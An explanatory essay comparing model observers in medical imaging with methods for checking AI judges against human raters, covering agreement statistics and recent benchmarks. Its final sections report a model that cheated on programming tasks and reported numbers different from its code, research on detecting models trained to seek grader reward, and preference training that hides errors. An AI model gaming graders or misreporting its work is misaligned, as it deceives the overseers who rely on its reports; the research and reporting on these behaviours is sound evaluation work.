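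To justify that default, the developer would need a test with lesions in realistic livers, patients of different sizes, and radiologists who have to search for the lesions. The test should also measure the change between the two doses, since the observer in the accelerated MRI study matched readers within the study's margin but missed most of the improvement that readers showed with one method. Running this test would mean doing much of the reader study that the model was supposed to replace.

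An FDA reviewer gave a similar answer when someone at the webinar asked whether models alone could support approval of a class III device. He said it was possible in theory but would be quite challenging, and suggested combining simulated and clinical data.

### A trial with simulated patients

In the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation (VICTRE), Badano and colleagues at the FDA tried to reproduce an entire human trial by computer. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, published in November 2018, describes their method.

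The human trial had already provided evidence for replacing mammography with tomosynthesis on a Siemens machine. In that trial, which ran from 2012 to 2016, 31 radiologists read images from 326 women who each had both kinds of scan. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 104 of the women.

Badano and colleagues generated 2,986 simulated breasts with randomly arranged fat, glands, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments. They matched the mix of breast densities to a screening population and used a mechanical model to compress each breast. They inserted two kinds of lesions in about two-thirds of the breasts: a spiky 5 mm mass slightly denser than the surrounding gland, and a cluster of five calcium specks, each a little under 0.2 mm across.

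A physics program then simulated the paths of individual X-rays through each breast to a detector. It produced a mammogram and 25 views over a 50-degree arc. The investigators reconstructed the views into a tomosynthesis volume with their own method because Siemens' was proprietary. Finally, 30 versions of a CHO evaluated small regions cut from the scans.

During development, the investigators adjusted the lesions until performance on mammography resembled published values. They did not look at tomosynthesis performance until they had finalized the models. The absolute AUC for mammography was therefore partly a result of tuning, but the improvement with tomosynthesis was a real prediction, even though the result from human readers already existed.

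The results were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Lesions | Trial | Mammography AUC | Tomosynthesis AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | VICTRE | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 (0.006) |
| All | Human | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 (0.017) |
| Masses | VICTRE | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 (0.008) |
| Masses | Human | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcifications | VICTRE | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 (0.004) |
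| Calcifications | Human | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 (0.032) |

Both trials favoured tomosynthesis overall. Their overall gains differed by 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.05 if we treat the trials as independent. The results are therefore compatible with equal gains, but also with a difference as large as the human gain.

The overall figures also depend on the mix of lesions. Half of VICTRE's lesions were masses and half were calcifications, while the human trial had 85 masses, 29 calcified lesions and some other kinds. Weighting VICTRE's results for masses and calcifications by the human trial's counts would raise its overall gain to about 0.074, which is further from the human trial's figure but still within sampling error.

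### The calcifications

For calcifications, performance with tomosynthesis rose in VICTRE but fell in the human trial. Badano and colleagues still describe the calcification results as consistent with the human trial, because both trials found a larger benefit for masses. The two changes for calcifications differ by 0.074, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.14, so chance is not a very good explanation. The human decline is not statistically significant by itself and comes from few lesions, so it does not establish that tomosynthesis makes calcifications harder to find, but it does count against VICTRE's prediction that they become easier to find.

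The model reader also did much better on calcifications than on masses in mammograms, while the radiologists did worse on calcifications. We would expect this if knowing the location removed most of the difficulty of detecting them. In experiments by Lago and colleagues, marking the location also made small signals in a stack much easier to detect. We cannot tell from VICTRE whether search caused the discrepancy, because the lesions and reconstruction software also differed from those in the human trial.

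VICTRE is good evidence that a simulation can predict which of two breast-imaging techniques will do better overall. But correctly predicting the direction of one comparison is a limited test, especially since there was already good reason to expect tomosynthesis to help with masses that overlapping tissue hides. The result does not validate the model reader for calcifications, and it provides very little evidence about CT dose.

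Tomosynthesis still needed human evidence after VICTRE. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024) report in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* that tomosynthesis was still a class III technology and that TMIST, a human trial with more than 100,000 participants, was under way. A trial in progress allows a stricter test than VICTRE faced, if the modellers publish their prediction before the human result.

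### Patients spared and anatomy simplified

The case for virtual trials is strongest where a human trial would be slow or harmful. The women in the tomosynthesis trial received radiation from two kinds of scan, and the trial took about four years. VICTRE exposed nobody to radiation and took about five months, including two weeks of computing for the main trial. Its investigators also knew where every lesion was, whereas the human trial needed biopsies and follow-up examinations to establish the truth.

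Simulation also allows comparisons that would be impractical with people, such as scanning the same virtual patient at ten doses, or with and without a tumour. *A framework for simulation of temporal evolution and longitudinal studies* (2025) describes virtual trials that follow simulated breasts as they change with age. A clinical trial of how changing breast density affects screening would be expensive and slow, and would face ethical limits.

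VICTRE's simplifications leave such trials open to criticism. *In silico imaging clinical trials* acknowledges that its model reader was given the target's location and shape, and that the shape was the same in every patient. Every simulated mass was 5 mm across, while about three-quarters of the cancers in the human trial measured at least 10 mm. Jha and colleagues warn that overly simple lesions, such as spheres, can lead to misleading conclusions. They recommend realistic simulations for identifying promising methods, but think clinical studies provide the most confidence before a method reaches patients.

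Adding more simulated patients cannot fix these problems, because the new cases use the same simplified anatomy and the same model reader. Pathmanathan and colleagues propose assessing a virtual trial's credibility hierarchically. For VICTRE, that would mean checking the simulated breasts, the simulated scanner and the model reader separately, as well as the final AUC, because errors in different parts can cancel out in the AUC but stop cancelling when the lesions or the scanner change.

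## How are AI evaluators checked against human raters today?

Developers usually check an AI evaluator by giving it outputs that people have already rated and measuring how often its ratings match theirs. In alignment work, AI evaluators now supply many of the preference labels used to train models, each recording which of two answers is better. They also grade answers against rubrics (lists of requirements) and score whole conversations for deception, harm or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

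Running a program can show whether it works, but no similar test can settle whether a reply flatters its user. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that such tasks have no ground truth and that human judgment defines the correct label. Imaging scientists can often check both the human reader and the model observer against a biopsy or an inserted lesion, whereas AI developers often have only human raters for comparison.

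Even if an AI evaluator scored every staged conversation as a careful person would, the model being tested might behave differently outside the test. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, uses one AI model to probe another and a judge to score the transcripts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

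### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high simply because one label is common. Cohen's kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues used to compare people with neural networks, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. For labels, the expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each one. If the judge gives label k to a share p_k of the items and the person gives it to a share q_k, then

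expected agreement = Σ p_k q_k.

Suppose a judge and a person each flag 10 of 100 replies as harmful, but only five replies are on both lists. They disagree on ten replies and agree on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had flagged 50 replies and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. In the first case, the judge missed half of the replies the person flagged, despite 90% agreement.

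Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

For simple labels, observed disagreement is how often two ratings of the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would differ. Alpha works with any number of raters, and different people can rate different items.

The two statistics also handle differences in leniency between raters differently. Suppose the judge flags 30 of the 100 replies, including all 10 that the person flags, so they agree on 80. Kappa uses each rater's own flagging rate, which gives an expected chance agreement of 66% and a score of 0.41. Alpha pools the ratings into a single rate of 20%, which gives an expected chance disagreement of 32% and a score of about 0.38. For scales such as 1 to 5, both statistics have versions that penalize small disagreements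 less than large ones.

As with model observers, a low value of either statistic does not show whether the AI judge differs from the human rater in criterion or sensitivity.

### Human agreement as the yardstick

Human raters disagree, so developers often compare how well an AI judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, made this comparison for 54 models, using 1,994 answers to questions with known reference answers. Three trained raters had scored each answer as wrong, partly right or right, and the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.80.

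Thirty-six judges passed the first test, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the raters' average score. A judge that marks every answer too harshly by the same amount can still pass this test, so the investigators then calculated each judge's average kappa with the individual raters. They called a judge "human-like" if this figure was within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people. Of the 36 judges, 23 fell within this range and four were above it.

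The width of that band depends on how much kappa varied among three raters, who form only three pairs. If all three pairs had almost the same kappa, the band would be so narrow that hardly any judge could fall inside it. If one rater had been careless, the two kappas involving that rater would have dropped, widening the band and letting in weaker judges. The margins in imaging studies are at least meant to reflect what difference would matter to a user.

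The results also suggest that a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, had the highest correlation with the raters, at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the much stronger GPT-5-chat.

Many benchmarks include a smaller check of their AI judges against human raters. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to decide, for example, whether a proposed formula met a list of scientific requirements. For each of three judging tasks, it compared the judge's labels with the majority label of five experts on 135 items. The kappas were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range between pairs of experts. If the labels were evenly split, a kappa of 0.82 on 135 items would have a margin of error of about ±0.1.

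Comparing these two kinds of kappa favours the judge, because a majority label contains fewer mistakes than one expert's label. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Two experts will then agree on 82% of items. The majority of five will be right on about 99%, so a judge as good as one expert would agree with the majority on about 89%. A judge that is right only 83% of the time would agree with the majority on 82%, so it would appear to match the experts while making 70% more mistakes than any of them. A fairer check would leave out each expert in turn and compare both that expert and the judge with the other four.

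### Checking a judge of chatbot behaviour

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Its rules forbid a chatbot to flatter users, defer to mistaken claims, express emotions as if it had them, or offer itself as a replacement for human company. The benchmark has 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations, and 3,147 checks. In each check, Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether a reply breaks one rule.

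The investigators compared this judge with human raters and also repeated the evaluation of 26 models with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96, so the broad order is unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks. But the models' violation rates ranged from 13.8% to 67.3%, and any reasonable judge would put models that far apart in roughly the same order. Judges can also share a mistake, as the neural networks did in Geirhos and colleagues' study.

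Some of the conclusions concern much smaller differences, such as the change in violation rate from 30.8% to 28.6% across three successive Claude Opus models. Suppose two models both break the rules on 30% of checks, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the clean replies from each. If the judge catches 90% of one model's violations but only 80% of the other's, perhaps because they are subtler, it will report rates of 30.5% and 27.5%, a difference of three percentage points created by the judge alone. A human check that mixes replies from all the models would show the judge's average catch rate but not how it differs between the two. The observer in the accelerated MRI study had a similar problem.

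Claude Opus 4.6 also helped choose the benchmark's contents. It screened the original conversations, and a rule became a check for a message only if Opus 4.6 judged that at least one of three older models had broken that rule in its reply. The benchmark would therefore omit any kind of violation that Opus 4.6 consistently misses. Human raters who reviewed its verdicts only on the benchmark's items could not discover these omissions.

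### Tests for replacing a rater

Several recent tests compare an AI judge with people to reach a yes-or-no decision on whether it can replace a human rater. The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater did, within a margin. Because the judge and the omitted rater are compared with the same people, the test avoids the problem with majority labels.

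The Statistical Turing Test, which He and colleagues published in the same year, replaces all of one rater's labels with the judge's and recalculates the group's agreement. It repeats this for each rater and averages the results. The judge passes if the average is within a margin above or below the original agreement, so a judge that makes the group much more consistent also fails. The margin comes from the difference in agreement between two groups of people.

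Both tests require the same people to rate every item. In practice, a crowd worker may rate a few items and leave, and some datasets do not record who gave which rating. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected did not meet the requirement. Their own AltRA-Test needs only several human ratings per item, whoever gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw items at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original.
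2. For each item, draw three of its human ratings to form a panel.
3. Make a copy of each panel and replace one randomly chosen rating in it with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels, R_h, and for the mixed panels, R_m.
5. Calculate the margin, which is 0.1 × (1 − R_h) for panels of three.
6. Add the margin to the change in agreement, R_m − R_h.
7. Repeat these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

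This is a non-inferiority test, so the judge may raise agreement by any amount. The panel's disagreement may grow by up to a tenth, so the margin is 0.01 when human alpha is 0.90, 0.04 when it is 0.60, and 0.08 when it is 0.20. The margin shrinks in proportion for larger panels, because replacing one rating out of ten changes alpha much less than replacing one out of three.

The margin limits how far the judge's agreement with people can fall below people's agreement with each other. In a panel of one judge and two people, two of the three pairs of raters include the judge. If everyone uses the labels at similar rates, the panel's alpha therefore differs from the human alpha by about two-thirds of the gap between judge–person and person–person agreement. When human alpha is 0.60, a judge whose alpha with people is about 0.54 is right at the limit.

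Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and less than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the more accurate judges. They also tried the test on a real dataset with independent labels, made up of small photographs on which people were 94% accurate. It accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

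### How often judges pass

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models as judges on the 20 datasets, which covered text, images, audio and video. With a default prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge–dataset pairs (35%). Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised the total to 95 (47%).

The higher figure is probably a little too high, because each judge had several attempts on the same items. A judge exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, which would rise to 23% over five independent attempts. These attempts were far from independent, so the actual chance is below 23%, but a developer who selects a prompt this way should still repeat the test on new items. A single method, a majority vote over several prompts, passed in 83 pairs.

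Results depended on the task. All 11 text judges passed on restaurant reviews, but none did on a dataset about persuasion. On a dataset about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90, even the best judge lowered the panel's alpha to 0.61. Human alpha was 0.20 on DICES-350, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. One of the 11 judges raised it under the default prompt, and another lowered it to 0.06. A developer can't infer from a judge's success on one kind of text that it will recognize harm in another.

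For preference labels, passing the test may mean very little. In most of the datasets where people chose between AI-generated outputs, human alpha was below 0.2. The test's margin grows as raters disagree more, which makes the test easier to pass. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. If the raters barely agree, a developer should first find out why, for example by testing rewritten instructions.

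### One seat on the panel

A pass shows only that a judge can replace one member of a panel, although the usual reason to use a judge is to save the cost of the whole panel.

Suppose three people each label 80% of items correctly and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right on 89.6% of items. Replacing one of them with an AI judge that has the same accuracy and independent errors leaves the vote just as accurate. Replacing all three with that judge lowers accuracy to 80% and almost doubles the number of mistakes. Even a judge that is right on 85% of items, more than any of the three people, would make more mistakes than their majority vote.

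Asking the same model three times does not recreate the panel, because its answers may agree closely but tend to repeat the same mistakes. A mixed panel can also repeat mistakes if the people and the judge share a bias. Omar and colleagues describe shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human ratings, since these tests count a shared error as agreement. When raters split into two groups with different views, a judge can also pass by following the larger group, which matters for questions with more than one defensible answer.

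### Can models judge safety research?

AI developers may want models to choose which safety research to pursue, a task on which experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with two pairs of researchers assigned to each question. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements within their pair and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After it, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

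The investigators kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, each with one researcher's preference as the correct answer. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time, but this estimate is somewhat noisy because the two scores being compared could come from different people. Agreement was 83% when a single other researcher had scored both proposals, though this was true of only 50 pairs.

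Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the labels 60% of the time, well below the human estimate of 77%. The other models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 19 models were all guessing independently, the best would reach about 60% roughly four times in ten, so Fable 5's 60% alone is weak evidence that it can do the task. Better evidence is that it improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. The gap between 60% and the human estimate of 77% is about two and a half times its standard error if we treat the pairs as independent, though they aren't quite, because they reuse 50 proposals.

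Baig and colleagues also looked for causes of the models' errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although the rubric in their instructions told researchers not to focus on this. Removing the question improved the models' performance by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a research question.

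Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, where the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. A score so far below half suggests that the model consistently applied the wrong standard, which may be easier to fix than an inability to tell the proposals apart.

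The labels also have limits. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the set-up gave researchers enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule partly supports this objection, since researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone, or six minutes for each. Because only clear-cut pairs were selected, the 77% applies to cases about which at least one person felt sure. A model that chooses research projects would also have to decide cases on which the researchers hardly agreed.

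### Separating severity from skill

Some researchers treat an AI judge as a measuring instrument and try to describe its errors separately. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing, to 17 AI judges and the human raters of 1,600 news summaries. The summaries received scores from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

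In its usual form, the model predicts the odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1:

log odds = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the dimension − threshold for score k.

If one judge's severity is 1 higher than another's, its odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 are lower by a factor of about 2.7 for every summary. Severity thus plays a role similar to an observer's criterion. Once the model accounts for severity, the remaining errors can show which summaries are hard to judge.

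In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) used signal detection theory to measure how well three small language models' scores for their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 168,000 trials. The score for each answer was the average log probability that the model gave to its own words.

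AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 from the lowest temperature to the highest, and the criterion also moved. A change in the criterion alone would have left AUC the same. The models did not become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature had changed the models' answers, so the AUCs being compared were not measured on the same items.

The study also shows that fitting bell curves to a model's scores can mislead. At a temperature of 1, the fitted sensitivity was 1.97 for Mistral 7B and 1.39 for Llama 3 8B, on a scale like d′ that allows the two classes to have different spreads. Cacioli concludes that Mistral separated right answers from wrong ones better. But AUC, which does not assume bell curves, was higher for Llama (0.77) than for Mistral (0.71). A sensitivity of 1.97 should correspond to an AUC of about 0.92. Cacioli does advise caution about Mistral's fitted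 values, which changed a good deal when he grouped the scores differently.

These models were assessing their own answers, which a change in temperature can alter. A judge rates existing text, so the result may not carry over. The more useful lesson for developers is to measure sensitivity and criterion separately after any change to a judge.

### A judge's response to no signal

An image sensor produces a small current, called dark current, even in complete darkness. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) apply the term to a judge's preference for one of two identical answers, where the only correct verdict is a tie.

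In an early experiment, Llama 3.1 8B compared 120 pairs of identical answers and chose a winner in 80 of them, a rate of 0.667. In all 80, the answers were empty or contained only spaces. It declared a tie on all 40 pairs that contained ordinary text. The system was mishandling empty inputs, but the overall rate alone would have suggested that the model often prefers one of two identical answers, whatever they contain.

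A judge that always declared a tie would have no dark current but would be useless, so Usami and colleagues require a judge to pass two tests. To show low dark current, it must prefer one of two identical answers less than 5% of the time. It must also pick the answer that a benchmark labels as better at least 75% of the time, with ties counted as failures. Both thresholds allow for sampling error.

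They tried two judges on 102 new items, with neutral instructions and with strict ones. Neither judge ever preferred one of two identical answers. With no failures in 102 trials, the true rate is probably below 2.9%. On the pairs with a better answer, each of which the judge saw in both orders, the verdicts were:

| Judge | Instructions | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
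| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

Both judges passed with neutral instructions but missed the 75% requirement with strict ones, Qwen3.6 only narrowly. The reasons seem to differ. When Qwen2.5 chose a winner, it was right 83% of the time with neutral instructions and 88% with strict ones, as we would expect from a stricter criterion. (One of its strict verdicts was unusable.) Qwen3.6 fell from 89% to 85%, so the strict instructions made it choose a winner less often and slightly less accurately. Usami and colleagues caution that such counts cannot prove which process was at work. Which instructions are better depends on how the judge will be used, since a tie may do little harm in a research study but is useless to a system that must choose an answer.

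Identical answers are also an easier test than the lesion-free images in a detection study, which still differ in their noise. Answers that are worded differently but equally good make a more revealing test. Llama 3.1 8B had declared a tie on every identical pair of ordinary text, but it never did so on 60 pairs of equally good answers. In 58 of them, it chose the answer in the same position before and after the investigators swapped the two.

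It is hard to prove that two differently worded answers are equally good, so Usami and colleagues also used computer programs. They wrote 96 sets of three short programs and checked them on every input in a limited range. Each set had two correct programs, written differently, and one faulty program. Three judges declared a tie on all 96 pairs of correct programs and also passed a test of whether they would choose a correct program over a faulty one. This result is encouraging, but the task was easy because the programs came from only eight simple templates.

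In a larger study of 485 items, another judge passed both tests with each set of instructions. With the strict instructions, it picked the labeled answer in 80% of its verdicts overall, but in only 58 of 154 (38%) on items that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions. The overall pass would have been of little use to a developer who wanted a judge for that purpose.

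## Where does the comparison between images and AI behaviour break down?

The statistics for comparing a model observer with human readers work just as well for comparing an AI evaluator with human raters. But judgments about AI behaviour often have no independent correct answer to check them against, and the raters may be poor models to copy. The evaluator may also share the faults of the system it evaluates, and developers may train that system to score well on its evaluations.

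### When there is no biopsy

Imaging scientists do not always have a biopsy either. For studies of breast-cancer detection, Jha and colleagues suggest biopsies for women with suspicious lesions and a year of follow-up for the rest. Where no reference test exists, three to five expert radiologists can read the images without seeing the AI method's results or one another's readings. The investigators then combine them by a rule they set in advance.

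Investigators can even compare measuring methods without knowing the true value for any patient. Suppose several methods measure how much tracer a tumour absorbs. The investigators assume that each method's reading is a straight-line function of the true uptake plus random error, and that the true values come from a bounded distribution. Because every method measures the same patients, they can estimate the slope of each line and the size of each method's error by statistical fitting. The better method has the smaller ratio of error to slope. For example, a method with an error of 2 and a slope of 1 is better than one with an error of 1.5 and a slope of 0.5, because the second method's error amounts to 3 in true uptake.

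All these methods assume that a true value exists, even if nobody knows it. In imaging, a tumour absorbed a particular amount of tracer, but there may be no true answer to whether a sarcastic comment is toxic.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines rating indeterminacy, in which a single rater would accept more than one rating of an item as reasonable. In ordinary disagreement, by contrast, each rater may be sure of a different answer. Indeterminacy arises when context is missing, such as whether the speakers are friends, or when the instructions define a term incompletely, for example if they don't specify whether "toxic" includes mild insults.

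Most rating tasks use forced choice, so a rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable still has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues would instead ask for a response set, meaning every rating the rater finds reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the response set can be only "yes", only "no", or both.

Forcing raters to choose one answer discards information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic, and 40% answer "yes". Each rater may have found only one answer acceptable, in which case 40% accept "toxic" as a reasonable description. But the same result could appear if 10% accepted only "yes", 30% accepted only "no", and the remaining 60% accepted both and split evenly when forced to choose. In that case, 70% accept "toxic" as a reasonable description. A website that removes comments when at least half of raters would accept that description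 should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

Losing this information can also reverse the ranking of two AI judges. Suppose that of 100 comments, 40 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless and 20 are arguable. When forced to choose, people call the arguable ones harmless. Judge A sorts the comments into the same three groups as people do but labels the arguable ones toxic when forced to choose, so it agrees with people on 80 comments. Judge B classes the arguable comments as clearly harmless and gets five of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees on 95. If a website's policy is to remove anything that a person could reasonably call toxic, and both judges supply response sets, A makes the right decision on all 100 comments and B on only 75.

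Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with eight commercial language models as judges. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement. When they scored the judges by whether they would filter the same content as people's response sets would, Mistral Small came first and Claude's consistency was 30% worse.

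The human response sets in these experiments were simulated. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the investigators assumed how often someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values taken from the AI judges, whose estimates ran from 10% to 53% on one task about fluent writing. The 30% gap therefore shows how badly forced choice could mislead if people are about as willing as the models to accept both answers, which the experiments did not measure. With the best forced-choice statistic, the loss from choosing the wrong judge stayed small until the assumed probability of accepting both answers reached 20% to 30%, but kappa and similar measures did worse even at low values.

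The nearest equivalent in imaging is the criterion, which Barrett and colleagues would set by the consequences of a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues likewise let the evaluator's user decide how to treat arguable cases. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible, or collecting response sets. In their experiments, when forced-choice ratings already existed, having about 100 items rated both ways was enough to recover most of the benefit. These methods let a developer check whether the judge and the raters treat the same comments as arguable, though they don't supply a correct answer for those comments.

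### Planting the answer

For some judgments, developers can set the correct answer in advance, as imaging scientists do when they insert a lesion into an image. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know whether a model does what its users or developers want, or what it expects its grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Nobody knows the answer for an ordinary model, so the team first trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to have known aims. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

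To test a model, researchers further trained a copy of it on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents might say that the grader favours one style of Python code and users favour another. The researchers trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader instead of the users. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of the three models followed.

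An earlier version of the method had failed on models of this kind. It used documents that described only one authority's preference, and the model's code changed by about the same amount whichever authority that was. The model's written reasoning showed that this happened because it could link one authority's preference to another's. After training on documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain style, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law. If the investigators had not known the models' aims, they might have mistaken such changes for obedience to whichever authority they were studying.

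Planted cases answer the objection about ground truth when someone can arrange the relevant fact, such as a hidden aim or a bug in a program. They have the same weakness as inserted lesions, since a model trained to please one authority is probably easier to recognize than one that picked up a weaker tendency by accident. They also can't settle whether a borderline comment is toxic, because there is no fact to plant.

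### Should an evaluator have people's limits?

Imaging scientists choose an observer according to what they are evaluating. For scanner hardware, Jha and colleagues recommend applying an ideal observer, which achieves the best possible performance, to the raw data before image reconstruction. For images that a radiologist will read, they prefer trained human readers, with an anthropomorphic observer as the substitute. Copying a radiologist's limits makes sense for these images, because an algorithm's ability to detect a lesion doesn't help the patient if the radiologist can't see it.

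People who rate AI outputs are in a different position. They may be the intended users, but often they are there to say whether an answer is correct or a program safe, and an output can mislead them about that. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones with and without the model's explanation. They recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading, and drew on 40 competition-level mathematics problems with answers from a language model. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight with an explanation. Three AI raters judged all 40, with and without a short space for reasoning before the verdict. The results were:

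| What the rater saw | Students correct | AI raters correct | Kappa between AI raters and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 84% | 55% | 0.07 |
| Answer, AI reasons first | – | 85% | 0.48 |
| Answer and explanation | 81% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Answer and explanation, AI reasons first | – | 91% | 0.49 |

The explanations did not help the students. Their accuracy dropped slightly, but with about 150 judgments in each condition, the drop could easily be due to chance.

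The last two rows of the table show the difference between matching people and exceeding them. Reasoning raised the AI raters' accuracy from 85% to 91%, though that gain is uncertain with only 40 problems, and their agreement with students stayed about the same. For the rest of their work, Zhu and colleagues chose the less accurate setting because it was closest to the students. This suited their aim of measuring whether an explanation would help a human user. A developer who wanted to catch wrong answers would have more reason to choose the more accurate one.

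Training a model on preferences may make its mistakes harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training and used AI raters to judge its answers to school arithmetic problems. Before preference training, when the raters saw the model's explanations, they rejected 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without them. After preference training, they rejected 60%. Zhu and colleagues think preference training makes explanations more fluent whether or not the answer is right, and so removes clues to the errors. Part of the drop may have another cause, because a model that improves makes its remaining mistakes on different, possibly harder questions.

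Experienced people can be misled as well. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in programming environments where it could cheat. An automated grader marked some attempts as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader had bugs, because the model's account of its solutions seemed honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had reported numbers different from those in its code. If peralice had recorded the first impression as the correct label, a comparison with human judgment would have counted the grader's correct verdicts as errors.

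### Why agreement cannot find a better evaluator

Suppose a rater marks 100 answers as right or wrong and judges 80 of them correctly. An evaluator that judges all 100 correctly will agree with the rater on 80. An evaluator that repeats all 20 of the rater's mistakes and adds five of its own will agree with the rater on 95, although it judges only 75 correctly.

Evaluators of very different accuracy can also agree with this rater equally often. If an evaluator disagrees with the rater on 20 answers, its accuracy could be anywhere from 60% (if the rater was right on all 20) to 100% (if the rater was wrong on all 20).

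Having several raters helps if their mistakes are independent. Two people who are each right 80% of the time will then agree with each other on 68% of answers, while a perfect evaluator will agree with each of them on 80%. The evaluator agrees with the raters more than they agree with each other, which suggests it may be more accurate. But if everyone misjudges the same 20 answers out of 100, the raters will agree with one another on all 100. The perfect evaluator will still agree with them on only 80, so it will look worse than any person, and a test for replacing a rater would reject it. Persuasive wrong answers are likely to cause such shared mistakes.

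There is still a good case for matching human judgment. Whether a reply is clear, polite or useful to the person who asked depends mostly on that person's reaction, so an evaluator that departs from it is wrong. Even on harder questions, a developer who trusts an evaluator over human raters needs independent evidence to tell better judgment from a new kind of error. Without that evidence, an evaluator that matches the raters will at least make familiar mistakes.

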